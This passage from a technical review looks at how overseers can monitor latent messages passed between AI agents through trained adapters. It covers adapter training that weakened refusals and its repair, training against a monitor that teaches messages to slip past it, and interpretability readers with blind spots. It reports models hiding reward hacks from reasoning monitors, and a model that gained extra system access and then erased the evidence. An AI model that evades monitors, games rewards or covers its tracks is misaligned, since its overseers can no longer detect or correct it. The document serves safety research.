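The training objective suggests why mathematics would have this effect. Supervised training minimises a sum with one term for each token of the reference solution:

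$$-\log p_r(y\mid q,z)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_r(y_t\mid q,z,y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $z$ the translated message and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the solution. The term for $t=1$ rewards any message that makes the receiver more likely to start on a solution. None of the reference solutions is a refusal, so no term in the sum penalizes the adapter for weakening refusals. An adapter can lower the loss by adding to every message a general push towards answering, and on a harmful request that push works against refusal. Huzaifa and colleagues offer a version of this as a possible explanation, but they haven't located such a push in the adapter's weights.

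Earlier research found a similar effect in single models, where further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Here, however, the model's own weights never change.

The pattern at least gives an overseer a quick test. Measuring the probability of a refusal takes one step of the receiver per request, whereas judging a full answer takes hundreds of steps and a second model. An operator could run this test on a fixed list of harmful requests after every change to the adapter. It wouldn't replace the full evaluation. With the trained adapter, the receiver had a 71 per cent chance of not opening with a refusal, but the compliance score was only 31, so many answers that didn't begin by refusing still gave no real help.

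### The same data with a different training method

Huzaifa and colleagues also trained adapters on harmless mathematics with reinforcement learning. In this method, the receiver writes several answers of its own to each problem and each answer gets a score. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. As before, only the adapters change. The adapters trained this way did much less damage, and the systems also solved more problems:

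| System | Harmful compliance: text | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 accuracy: text | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 | 7.9 | 51.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| Chain of three | 3.2 | 31.7 | 19.6 | 58.3% | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Experts and summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 80.6% | 76.8% | 79.0% |

With reinforcement learning, the two-agent system complied slightly less often than its receiver did alone, and the expert system complied less than half as often as its text version. The chain of three still did worse than its text version, with a score of 19.6 that was six times as high.

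Huzaifa and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety depends heavily on the training objective, without explaining why the two methods differ so much. The formula for reinforcement learning points to a likely reason. For a group of answers to one problem, with rewards $R_k$, each answer gets a weight

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. Suppose the receiver writes eight answers, of which six are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0). The right answers get a weight of about 0.58 each and the wrong ones about −1.73, and the eight weights add up to zero. If all eight answers open with the same word, the six pushes up and the two pushes down on that word cancel. (They cancel exactly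 only if the answers are equally long, because the method averages over each answer's length.) Training changes the parts where right and wrong answers differ, and those are mostly in the working.

Supervised training has no such cancellation, because every example pushes the first word towards the reference solution's opening. This would explain why supervised training changes the start of the answer more, which is where the refusals disappeared. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the chain of three.

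Both methods can train an adapter end to end because neither needs a target for the message. Without a target, a message is hard to check, but that alone can't have made these systems unsafe, since reinforcement learning also has no target and did less harm. An overseer who hears that an adapter was trained end to end should therefore ask exactly what the training rewarded.

### Repairing a system through its adapters

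People who control an adapter's training or some of its data can deliberately raise harmful compliance much further, sometimes with no loss on ordinary tasks. Huzaifa and colleagues tried to repair nine such compromised systems, three for each arrangement of agents, without changing the agents.

The repair used reinforcement learning for 300 steps, half of them on harmful requests and half on mathematics. On a harmful request, an answer $y$ to a request $q$ earned

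$$R_{\text{safe}}=\big[-C(y)-J(q,y)+S(y)\big]\cdot g(y)$$

$C$ is 0 if the answer opens with a common refusal phrase and 1 if it doesn't. $J$ is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how fully the answer complies. $S$ is the share of the answer's letters that are Latin, which discourages gibberish, and $g$ shrinks the reward for very short answers. A full-length refusal in English earns 1 and full compliance earns −1. An answer that apologises and then complies earns 0, so the system can't earn the full reward just by apologising. On mathematics, the system was rewarded for correct answers.

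Average harmful compliance in the nine systems fell from 70.3 to 4.8. Every repaired system also scored lower than its harmlessly trained version on all four test sets. The repaired pair and the repaired chain were still slightly worse than their text versions, averaging 5.6 and 6.3 compared with 4.4 and 3.2. The repaired expert system averaged 2.4, far below the 12.5 it scored with text.

Two of the four tests overlapped with the repair, which trained on harmful requests from AdvBench and used the same judge that StrongREJECT uses for grading. HarmBench is a fairer test because the repair used neither its requests nor its classifier. Average compliance on HarmBench fell from 72.6 to 6.5, so the repair clearly carried over to new requests and a different judge.

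The repaired systems averaged 67.4 per cent on MATH-500, close to the 67.2 per cent for harmlessly trained adapters. On GPQA-Diamond they averaged 33.6 per cent, compared with 36.4. Nearly all of that loss came from the two-agent system, which fell from 35.7 per cent to an average of 27.9, not much better than guessing among four answers. The other two systems lost about 0.2 points each.

The repair may also make the system refuse too much, which the study didn't measure. Training rewarded only refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to mathematics problems. A repaired system might therefore refuse to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and its mathematics scores wouldn't reveal the problem. Before using such a repair, an operator would need to test the system on harmless requests that sound risky.

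The results support both views of the adapter. Someone who audited only the agents would have found nothing wrong, because their weights were identical to the published ones and the receiver, tested alone, still opened with a refusal about four times in five. Yet the two-agent system with the harmlessly trained adapter complied with harmful requests about seven times as often as the same agents using text. All of the change was in the adapter's 27 million numbers. A safety test of an agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave behind an adapter, and a test of the whole system applies only to the adapter version tested.

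The change is also easy to reverse, because all of it is in the adapter. A company can retrain the adapter without altering the models, which may be serving many other systems. Nobody had to understand the messages to make the repair, because the judge read only the receiver's final answers and the training worked backwards from those answers to the adapter.

These experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether frontier models would lose their refusals in the same way. Huzaifa and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their scores, but rises of more than 25 points over 1,133 requests are far too large to be due to chance.

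### Whether training makes messages unreadable or compressed

End-to-end training might make messages unreadable, compress them, or teach the adapter to get messages past a monitor. People who worry about this training often mix these effects together, but each can happen without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

The argument that end-to-end training can make messages unreadable is mostly theoretical. Suppose a message consists of two numbers and the receiver's answer depends only on their sum. The messages (3, 1) and (1, 3) then have the same effect, so training doesn't favor either. One training run might settle on (3, 1) and another, with different starting weights, on (1, 3). Someone who had learned to read the first adapter's messages would misread the second's, even though neither adapter's messages contain hidden information. Real messages have thousands of numbers,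 and the receiver uses them in complicated ways, so many more messages can have the same effect.

If this is right, every retraining could break an overseer's tools for reading messages, and the overseer would have to rebuild or at least recheck them each time. An untrained adapter's output is no more readable than a trained one's, so this doesn't mean that training destroys readability. To show that training makes messages harder to read, researchers would have to apply the same reading method at several points during training and find that it works less well over time. Huzaifa and colleagues didn't measure readability. Engineers can also add readability to the training objective. For example, the adapters between diffusion models first learned to preserve a particular label, which gave an auditor something definite to look for.

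Even if an overseer can read a message, that might not be enough. Suppose a tool correctly reports that a message contains a three-step plan. The message could also carry the push towards answering that appears to suppress refusals, and a summary of the plan would omit it. The overseer would have to test how the message affects the receiver as well as read it.

There is better evidence for compression, but the compression usually comes from the design rather than the training. Interlat's messages are eight states long and Vision Wormhole's are a fixed size because their designers chose those sizes. The training objective used by Huzaifa and colleagues has no term for length or size. Their adapter between Llama and Qwen shrinks each state only because the receiver's states are smaller, and it does so before training as well as after. The two-agent system used fewer tokens with the adapter,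 511 per question instead of 729, but those savings come from text the agents no longer have to write and don't show how densely the latent message is packed.

Training can also compress in the sense of dropping information that the receiver doesn't need. If an adapter is scored only on final answers, training neither rewards nor penalizes keeping the sender's other thoughts, so they may remain. This matters for privacy because a hospital's agent might pass on patient details that are irrelevant to the receiver's answer.

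A compressed message can still be easy to read. Anyone with the right program can open a compressed file, and a message with fewer numbers gives an overseer less to examine. StateBridge's messages, by contrast, take up far more space than the text but stay close to the vectors for ordinary words, which should make them easier to read.

### Whether training teaches an adapter to evade monitors

Evasion also requires a training signal that depends on what the monitor detects. Huzaifa and colleagues had no monitor on the messages, so their adapters can't have learned to avoid one. Their systems became less safe because nothing in the supervised objective protected refusals. The best evidence about evasion comes instead from the written reasoning that models produce before they answer.

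Developers read a model's written reasoning, or have another model read it, to find out whether the model is cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety that depends on how companies choose to develop their models. Google's October 2026 post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of how this monitoring can fail. During one training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

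The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted on LessWrong by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so it did not produce Gemini 4 Argon itself. Over the course of training, Google observed three changes:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
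- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning was less reliable than before but not useless.

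For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though it comes from only two small runs.

All of this concerns text. Applying it to adapters is an inference, since no published experiment has trained an adapter under a penalty from a monitor and then measured what the monitor missed. The reasoning behind the inference is simple enough. Suppose engineers want fewer alarms and add the monitor's score $M$ to the training loss, with a weight $\mu$:

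$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\mu\,M(z)$$

The adapter can lower $M$ by leaving out whatever triggered the monitor, as the engineers hope, or by sending the same thing in a form the monitor doesn't detect. With the receiver that uses only the sum of two numbers, and a monitor that raises an alarm when the first number is high, training would change the message from (3, 1) to (0, 4). The alarm stops and the receiver behaves exactly as before. The loss is the same as if the problem had gone away, so the engineers couldn't tell from it which had happened.

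Adapters may be more prone to this than written reasoning. A latent message doesn't have to stay roughly grammatical and on topic, a requirement that limits how a model can rephrase text. If the monitor is itself a neural network, training can also compute which changes to the message would lower the monitor's score, instead of finding them by trial and error. But an adapter is small and works with two frozen models. It can only use encodings that the receiver already responds to, and an adapter that consists of a single matrix can't learn to treat rare, worrying messages differently. The risk therefore probably grows with the size of the adapter, though nobody has measured that.

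The pressure can also arise without any penalty in the loss. If engineers train ten adapters and keep the one that triggers the fewest alarms, they are selecting for low monitor scores, and some of those scores may be low because the monitor fails to detect problems. Repeating this over many versions could have a similar effect to a penalty, but more slowly.

Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The equivalent for adapters would be to train them and choose between versions without using any monitor that reads the messages. Engineers can still train for safety by scoring the receiver's final answers, as the repair did. A system can also learn to fool a judge of final answers, but that judge at least reads the harmful answer itself, and the operator can check the result with another judge that wasn't used in training. The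 repair used HarmBench's classifier for this check.

An operator would also need to check whether a monitor has got worse. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI warn that changes in training methods, data or scale could weaken the monitoring of written reasoning, and they propose a suite of tests to track it. An operator could test an adapter in the same way by keeping a fixed set of sender states known to contain something worrying, passing them through each new version of the adapter, and recording how many the monitor catches and how the receiver behaves. If the monitor catches fewer of them while the receiver's behaviour stays the same, the information is still reaching the receiver.

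## Turning adapter traffic into readable text

An operator can use a fixed set of worrying test messages to check whether a monitor still works, but not to learn what an unfamiliar message contains. For that, an overseer needs a reader, meaning any method that turns internal states into words. Researchers developed the current readers to study single models. These readers identify the subject of a state fairly well but are much worse at the details.

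### From a state to words

The simplest reader is the logit lens, which needs no training. A language model's last step multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix, $W_U$, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step early, to a state $h$ from a middle layer, and lists the $k$ tokens with the highest scores:

$$\mathrm{LL}_k(h)=\mathrm{top}_k\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

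Suppose each state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words, with rows of (1, 0) for "Paris", (0.8, 0.6) for "France" and (−1, 0.5) for "bread". The state (2, 1) gives "Paris" a score of 2.0, "France" 2.2 and "bread" −1.5, so "France" comes first in the list, followed by "Paris". Normalising the state rescales the scores but keeps the order. An overseer still has to guess how the words fit together.

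An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by further training a copy of the model whose states they want to read. The question goes in as ordinary text, with a placeholder for each state. After the oracle's second layer, the software takes the vector $r$ that the oracle has computed at a placeholder and adds the state $h$, scaled to the same length:

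$$r'=r+\|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The oracle then writes its answer as usual. It trains only on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction told the model to do, whether a review is positive, or which words came just before a given state. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on about a million examples took ten hours on one high-end chip.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one game, Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internal states. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind. Each oracle read only the model it came from or further-trained versions of that model.

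A natural language autoencoder learns to describe states without anyone supplying the right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models. The first, the verbaliser $V$, takes a state $h$ and writes a short English description $d$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training minimises

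$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{d\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[1-\cos\big(R(d),h\big)\big]$$

The loss is zero when the rebuilt state has exactly the right direction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what thoughts a state encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Training instead uses the quality of the reconstruction as a proxy for the description's accuracy. Before this joint training, both models learn from descriptions written by another language model, so they start with ordinary English.

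Researchers already use these autoencoders to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions two examples at Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither its prompt nor its output mentioned grading. In the other example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of the model's states characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

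Both methods would probably miss information that an adapter carried in the length of its vectors. The oracle software rescales states, so two states that point the same way but differ in length become the same input. The autoencoder's objective also ignores length, so training does not reward the verbaliser for describing it.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a readable description

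An autoencoder is itself a channel trained end to end. The description is the message, the reconstructor is the receiver, and joint training scores only the reconstruction. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this kind of score cannot guarantee that people will understand the message.

Suppose one state is about trademarks and another about copyright. The first pair of models below uses the two words normally, while the second swaps them in both the verbaliser and the reconstructor:

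| State | First pair's description | Rebuilt state | Second pair's description | Rebuilt state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), about trademarks | "trademark" | (1, 0) | "copyright" | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), about copyright | "copyright" | (0, 1) | "trademark" | (0, 1) |

Both pairs reconstruct perfectly, but anyone who reads the second pair's descriptions will be wrong every time. The same is true of any relabelling $\sigma$ that replaces each text with a different one and that the reconstructor can undo:

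$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

Because the relabelling cancels out, it changes what the words mean without changing any reconstruction score, so even a high score cannot rule it out.

The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders swap words. Starting from English descriptions makes a wholesale swap unlikely, and better reconstruction may still tend to go with better descriptions among the autoencoders that training produces. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner in which two autoencoders reconstructed the states about equally well, though one gave far less plausible descriptions. One had started from ordinary descriptions and the other from implausible ones. After joint training, their reconstructions explained 70 and 68 per cent of the variation in the states. A judge model rated 7.6 per cent of the ordinary autoencoder's claims plausible,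 down from 21 per cent before that training, and 0.7 per cent of the other's.

### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï therefore tested how much a judge could learn from the descriptions. The test used published autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, it changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one.

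The judge, another language model, read the autoencoder's description of a single state from near the end of the conversation and chose the account that followed from it. Its score is the share of false accounts it ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

Edits can leave traces, so a judge may recognise the original account without any evidence. To measure this, Denamganaï reran each test with a description from a different conversation and used the result as a floor. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right description closes:

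$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

With Qwen's descriptions, the judge scored 61.5 per cent and the floor was 56.3, so the gain is 0.052 / 0.437, or about 12 per cent. The table also gives the gains on an easier test, in which the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations:

| What the judge reads | Gain when choosing between conversations | Gain against close false accounts |
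|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 95% | 100% |
| Autoencoder description, Gemma | 77% | 26% |
| Autoencoder description, Qwen | 73% | 12% |
| Oracle's answer, Gemma, same layer as the autoencoder | 60% | 19% |
| Oracle's answer, Gemma, the oracle's default layer | 47% | 8% |
| Logit lens, Gemma | 21% | 7% |
| Logit lens, Qwen | 6% | 2% |

Rewording the true accounts barely changed the gains from the autoencoders' descriptions, leaving them at 25 per cent for Gemma and 12.5 per cent for Qwen, but it lowered the gain from the transcript to 92 per cent. The transcript figures are slightly inflated because Denamganaï kept only false accounts that another judge could reject by reading the same transcript, but the gap is still very large. An autoencoder description of this quality would probably reveal that an agent's message concerned a payment, but might not show whether the agent was trying to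 approve the payment or stop it.

The comparison is less fair to the other readers. The oracle's prompt was always "Describe this text" and didn't include the accounts the judge would have to choose between. An overseer with a specific question could ask the oracle directly, and oracles are trained to answer such questions. The judge saw the logit lens's output as a raw list of 30 words from one layer, but lenses work better when another model summarises lists from many layers.

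Some of the detail may have been missing from Qwen's state before any reader tried to interpret it. Denamganaï trained a simple probe to predict a numerical summary of the conversation from that state. The probe gained 17 per cent against the close false accounts, and about 5 per cent after rewording. A single state near the end of a conversation may not hold much detail that such a probe can recover. A latent message usually contains many states, so reading all of them might recover more, but this test didn't measure how much more.

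Reading the same state with two methods gives different information. On Gemma's states, 71 per cent of the points in the oracle's answers had no support in the autoencoder's descriptions, and 84 per cent of the points in the descriptions had no support in the oracle's answers. In the first conversations Denamganaï inspected, the oracle mostly described the content of the conversation, while the autoencoder mostly described the format and plan of the coming reply. An overseer could therefore cover more by using both, but a disagreement between them doesn't prove that either is wrong.

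Invented details are a worse problem than missing ones. Denamganaï also cites a benchmark by Camila Blank and colleagues, who found that nearly every autoencoder description they examined contained some claim that the surrounding text contradicted. An overseer can catch such errors by checking the description against the text, but has no text to check if the sender composed its message without writing anything.

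### A cause the descriptions leave out

The transcript shows what a user asked for but not always why a model answered as it did. A reader could add information about the why that no text log contains.

Denamganaï gave each model multiple-choice questions to answer with a single letter. The model answered first without help and then with a hint, such as a professor's opinion or the code of a hidden grading program. In some cases the hint pointed to a wrong option and the model switched to it, so the hint had caused the answer. In the control cases, the same hint pointed to the option the model had already chosen, and the model kept it. Both kinds of transcript show a hint pointing to a letter and the model answering with that letter. Telling them apart requires the run without the hint, which no reader had access to.

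The states contained the information. A linear probe trained on labelled examples read the states just before the answer. On two sets of questions, it ranked a case caused by the hint above a control case 73 and 72 per cent of the time for Qwen, and 87 and 76 per cent for Gemma. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Qwen's figures may be somewhat high, because Denamganaï tried nine positions in the text and kept the one where the probe did best.

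The descriptions contained very little of this. The judge gained nothing reliable from them for either model, and no other way of scoring the descriptions or states gained more than 8 per cent. All 465 descriptions of Qwen's states at that position, and all 630 of Gemma's, were about things like the question, its topic and the act of answering, and none mentioned a hint. The oracle and the logit lens did no better.

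The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact question, while a description has to be useful for any question. An overseer who knows what to look for and can produce labelled examples should probably train a probe. Readers are meant for all other cases, but here a general description left out the most important fact.

### Private conventions

Two models trained together can develop a code that nobody else can interpret. If a verbaliser and its reconstructor did this, it might explain why an outside judge gets so little information from the descriptions.

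Denamganaï tested this by running each autoencoder's reconstructor on the other's descriptions. The reconstructor converted the description and the candidate accounts into states, and the accounts whose states were closest in direction to the description's ranked highest. An outside reconstructor has never trained with the verbaliser, so it can't have learned the private code the verbaliser shares with its own reconstructor.

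With Qwen's descriptions, the outsider did as well as the partner, gaining 0.3 percentage points more (interval from 6.8 points in the partner's favour to 7.4 in the outsider's). With Gemma's descriptions, the partner gained 12.2 points more than the outsider (interval 4.5 to 19.9), so that pair seems to share something an outsider misses. That advantage reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, and it is unclear why. Private conventions can therefore make descriptions harder for outsiders to use, but they don't explain the main failure, which is that both autoencoders were poor at separating true accounts from close false ones even when their own reconstructors did the reading.

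A separate test on Qwen's autoencoder checked whether its reconstructor depended on the verbaliser's exact wording. Having another model reword a description without changing its meaning typically moved the rebuilt state only 2 per cent as far as replacing it with an unrelated description would. Shuffling the original words moved it 15 per cent as far. The reconstructor evidently relies mostly on the ordinary meanings of words and partly on their order. But about one rewording in twenty moved the state by more than 25 per cent, and a person reading the text couldn't have predicted which ones would.

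This is mildly encouraging for autoencoders but weak evidence about adapters. An autoencoder starts from English descriptions and must produce its messages in words. An end-to-end adapter usually has neither constraint, so less keeps its messages close to a code that others can read.

### Better training, and too much of it

Bazzani and Mossing changed the autoencoder's design and training, using Qwen3-8B. Their starting version describes one state from layer 24. The improved version also uses the states at 27 other layers and a summary of earlier positions in the text. In a short final training phase, a judge model rewards verifiably true claims and penalises verifiably false ones.

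These changes improved most of their test scores. The final phase made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but it has to be brief. When the researchers applied the judge's rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, a safe way to avoid false claims.

Some of the results are more hopeful than Denamganaï's. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own states than when it read the text itself. The descriptions revealed information that the model had but didn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate still from the text alone, so an overseer with a strong model and a text log may gain less from the descriptions.

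Longer training doesn't always help. In 12 training runs of 500 rounds each, every test score improved dramatically in the first 100 rounds. After that, some kept improving, others levelled off, and two declined even as the reconstructions got better. One of those two measured whether descriptions revealed a technique the model could have used on a mathematics problem, and the other came from the test on the periods of books.

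Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may crowd out information that helps an auditor but contributes little to the reconstruction. A verbaliser could earn an excellent reconstruction score by repeating the text that produced the state, but an auditor who already had that text would learn nothing. Engineers should therefore use auditing tests, not the reconstruction score, to decide when to stop training.

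None of the changes improved the detection of misleading hints. In this test, a symbol marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in the last one. Bazzani and Mossing read the state at the last symbol and suggest that states may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. Another possible explanation is that they read the state before the hint had taken effect, since Denamganaï's probe was close to chance at the end of the hint and did best just before the answer. For an overseer of agents, the choice of which states to read can therefore matter as much as the choice of reader.

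The amount of writing required also affects that choice. Describing each state in an 80-state message separately would require 80 short texts, and agents exchange latent messages largely to avoid writing. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging neighbouring states before describing them. Averaging groups of 16 would reduce the 80 descriptions to five.

Whether averaging loses information depends on how widely that information is spread across the states. When Qwen3-8B had invented a record or a result, its descriptions revealed this more often as the averaged group grew, until the group extended beyond the invented passage. Secret words in the Taboo game, which mostly appear in descriptions of the first states of a reply, became harder to find as the group grew. A signal confined to one state of a latent message would be similarly easy to lose.

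### Readers with blind spots

One might expect a reader trained on a particular model's states to become a specialist in that model's secrets. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with five different secret words, and then trained an oracle on the states of each version. They also trained one on the original model. These are the results for the versions that trained only on the game and were willing to give hints:

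| The oracle trained on states from | Named the secret word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A version with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A version with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the matching word was the worst at reporting it. Simple probes could still recover the word from the oracle's internal states, so the oracle had received the information but had learned not to include it in its answers. With versions trained to refuse any request for the word, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another.

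An overseer who trains an oracle on an adapter's traffic might run into the same problem. The secret word was present throughout the oracle's training data, and an oracle trained on adapter traffic could likewise miss anything present in every message. This might include the general push towards answering that may have weakened refusals in Huzaifa and colleagues' systems. It would be safer to keep a second oracle trained on ordinary states, and to test both with messages that contain a known concept.

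A description that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the message is harmless, because the reader may have learned to leave out what the overseer is looking for. Readers seem better suited to giving investigators leads than to serving as the main safeguard.

### Before or after translation

An overseer can read a message on the sender's side of the adapter or on the receiver's. On the sender's side, the states come from a known model doing ordinary work, which is what current readers are for. Suppose the overseer wants to know some fact $Y$ about the sender's text, for instance whether it contained a password. Denamganaï proves that a state can't contain more information about such a fact than the text does, and that a description can't contain more than the state. An adapter $f$ that takes in only the sender's states adds one more step to this chain:

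$$I\big(Y;\text{description of }f(h)\big)\le I\big(Y;f(h)\big)\le I(Y;h)\le I(Y;\text{text})$$

Here $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Each step can lose information about the sender's text but can't add any. So to find out what the sender knew, the overseer should read the text if there is one, or the sender's own states if there isn't.

The receiver may get something quite different. The adapter might drop the password, in which case reading the sender's states would cause a false alarm. It might also add an influence of its own, like the push towards answering, that wouldn't show up on the sender's side. An overseer worried about the adapter itself has to read on the receiver's side.

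Adapter traffic is harder to turn into text, partly because of where adapters deliver their vectors. The oracles and autoencoders above read hidden states from a model's middle layers. Interlat and the adapters of Huzaifa and colleagues deliver vectors at the receiver's input, and other adapters deliver keys and values. Engineers generally can't convert one layer's keys and values back into the hidden state that produced them. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the keys and values contain 2,048 numbers, while the hidden state has 4,096.

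One way around this is to apply the reader to the receiver's middle-layer states after the receiver has processed the message. The receiver computes those states anyway, and they are probably more similar to the reader's training data than the adapter's raw output is. They might still be unusual if the message is unlike any text.

If an adapter is fitted to match the receiver's ordinary states, its output should be easier to read after translation because it resembles those states. There is some evidence that a reader can handle translated states like these. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to describe features from sparse autoencoders. The model receives a feature's direction, the set of numbers by which that feature changes a state, and writes a short label such as "river names".

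To read features from two smaller Gemma models, the researchers fitted a linear adapter for each, mapping its states to the large model's states on ordinary text. A feature is a change to a state, and a linear adapter translates a given change the same way whatever the state, as the simple maps in Vision Wormhole do. The researchers could therefore translate each feature just by multiplying its direction by the adapter's matrix.

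With the adapter, the labels agreed with reference labels for 18.2 per cent of 1,000 features from the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 17.6 per cent for a reader trained specially for that model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, agreement was 32.8 per cent with the adapter and 37.6 per cent with the special reader. Two other sets of features gave similar patterns. The large reader's labels agreed with the reference labels for 52.3 per cent of its own model's features. The reference labels are imperfect, and the researchers ran each test only once.

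So an adapter can carry one model's internal directions into a reader built for another, with little or no loss compared with a reader built specially for these small models. Translation can't add information about the original, but the 1-billion-parameter result shows that it can deliver existing information to a more capable reader, which the chain of inequalities doesn't capture. However, the models all came from one family and split text into the same tokens, and a single feature's direction is much simpler than a message.

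This suggests giving the overseer a separate adapter for reading. The agents could communicate through an adapter trained end to end, while a second adapter, fitted to match, sends a copy of the sender's states to one good reader, so nobody would need to train a new reader for every agent. The reading adapter would show only what the sender put in, so the overseer would still have to check separately how the agents' adapter changed it.

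In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) share the work another way, by training one sparse autoencoder for four models of about 1 billion parameters from different families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of features, so a feature's label can serve for every model. The shared version explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in the models' states as separate sparse autoencoders. Engineers can later add a new model without changing the features or their labels.

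An adapter might send features from the shared list as the message itself. When Ognev and colleagues decoded one model's features with another model's decoder, they recovered about 75 per cent of the variation in the second model's states. All four models had helped to choose the active features, so a sender working alone might do worse. An overseer could look up each feature in the message, subject to the usual doubts about labels, but the message would lose a good deal of detail. The researchers didn't test such an adapter between agents.

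Messages from end-to-end adapters are the hardest case, and the evidence so far comes from easier ones. Karvonen and colleagues, Denamganaï and Bazzani and Mossing tested their readers on states that language models had computed in the usual way, and Meng and colleagues used feature directions. An oracle or a verbaliser will produce fluent English for almost any vector, so a plausible description of an adapter's output isn't evidence that the description is accurate.

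Researchers could measure this by combining Denamganaï's test with the invented facts that Cheng and colleagues used. The sender would learn four made-up pairs of words, and a judge would try to pick out the true pairs from descriptions of the message before and after translation. The receiver would answer the same questions from the message itself. If the receiver answered correctly but the judge succeeded only with the descriptions made before translation, the facts would be passing through the adapter in a form the reader missed.

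## Logging messages and testing their influence

An overseer who can't turn a message into reliable text can still record it, compare it with ordinary traffic and test how it affects the receiver. Kaur and colleagues propose a monitoring system, Verifiable Latent Alignments, that does all three from the platform hosting the agents. The platform fits the system only on harmless messages, so it doesn't need examples of every kind of harmful message.

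### A log that links messages to actions

The system writes a private record of each latent message it monitors. The record contains the message, the sender's and receiver's hidden states, the receiver's score for every action it could take, details of the task, and an identifier. The system attaches the same identifier to the receiver's next public action, so an investigator who notices a suspicious bid can find the exact message that came before it. Matching messages to actions by time would be error-prone when several agents were active at once.

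The amount of storage needed depends on what the agents send. In Kaur and colleagues' system, each message is a single vector. At 16 bits per number, a pair of 4,096-number vectors takes up about 16 kilobytes, so 10,000 pairs would take up 164 megabytes. Brito and Baquero's agents sent about 279 megabytes of KV cache per question, which would come to 2.8 terabytes for 10,000 questions. A platform with messages of that size might instead save the senders' inputs and recompute a cache when an investigator needs it.

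Signing the records makes later changes detectable, but a compromised program can produce a valid signature for bad data, as Beheshti and Xu point out about signed caches. The log also needs protection because the saved states may reveal whatever the senders had read.

### How unusual a message is

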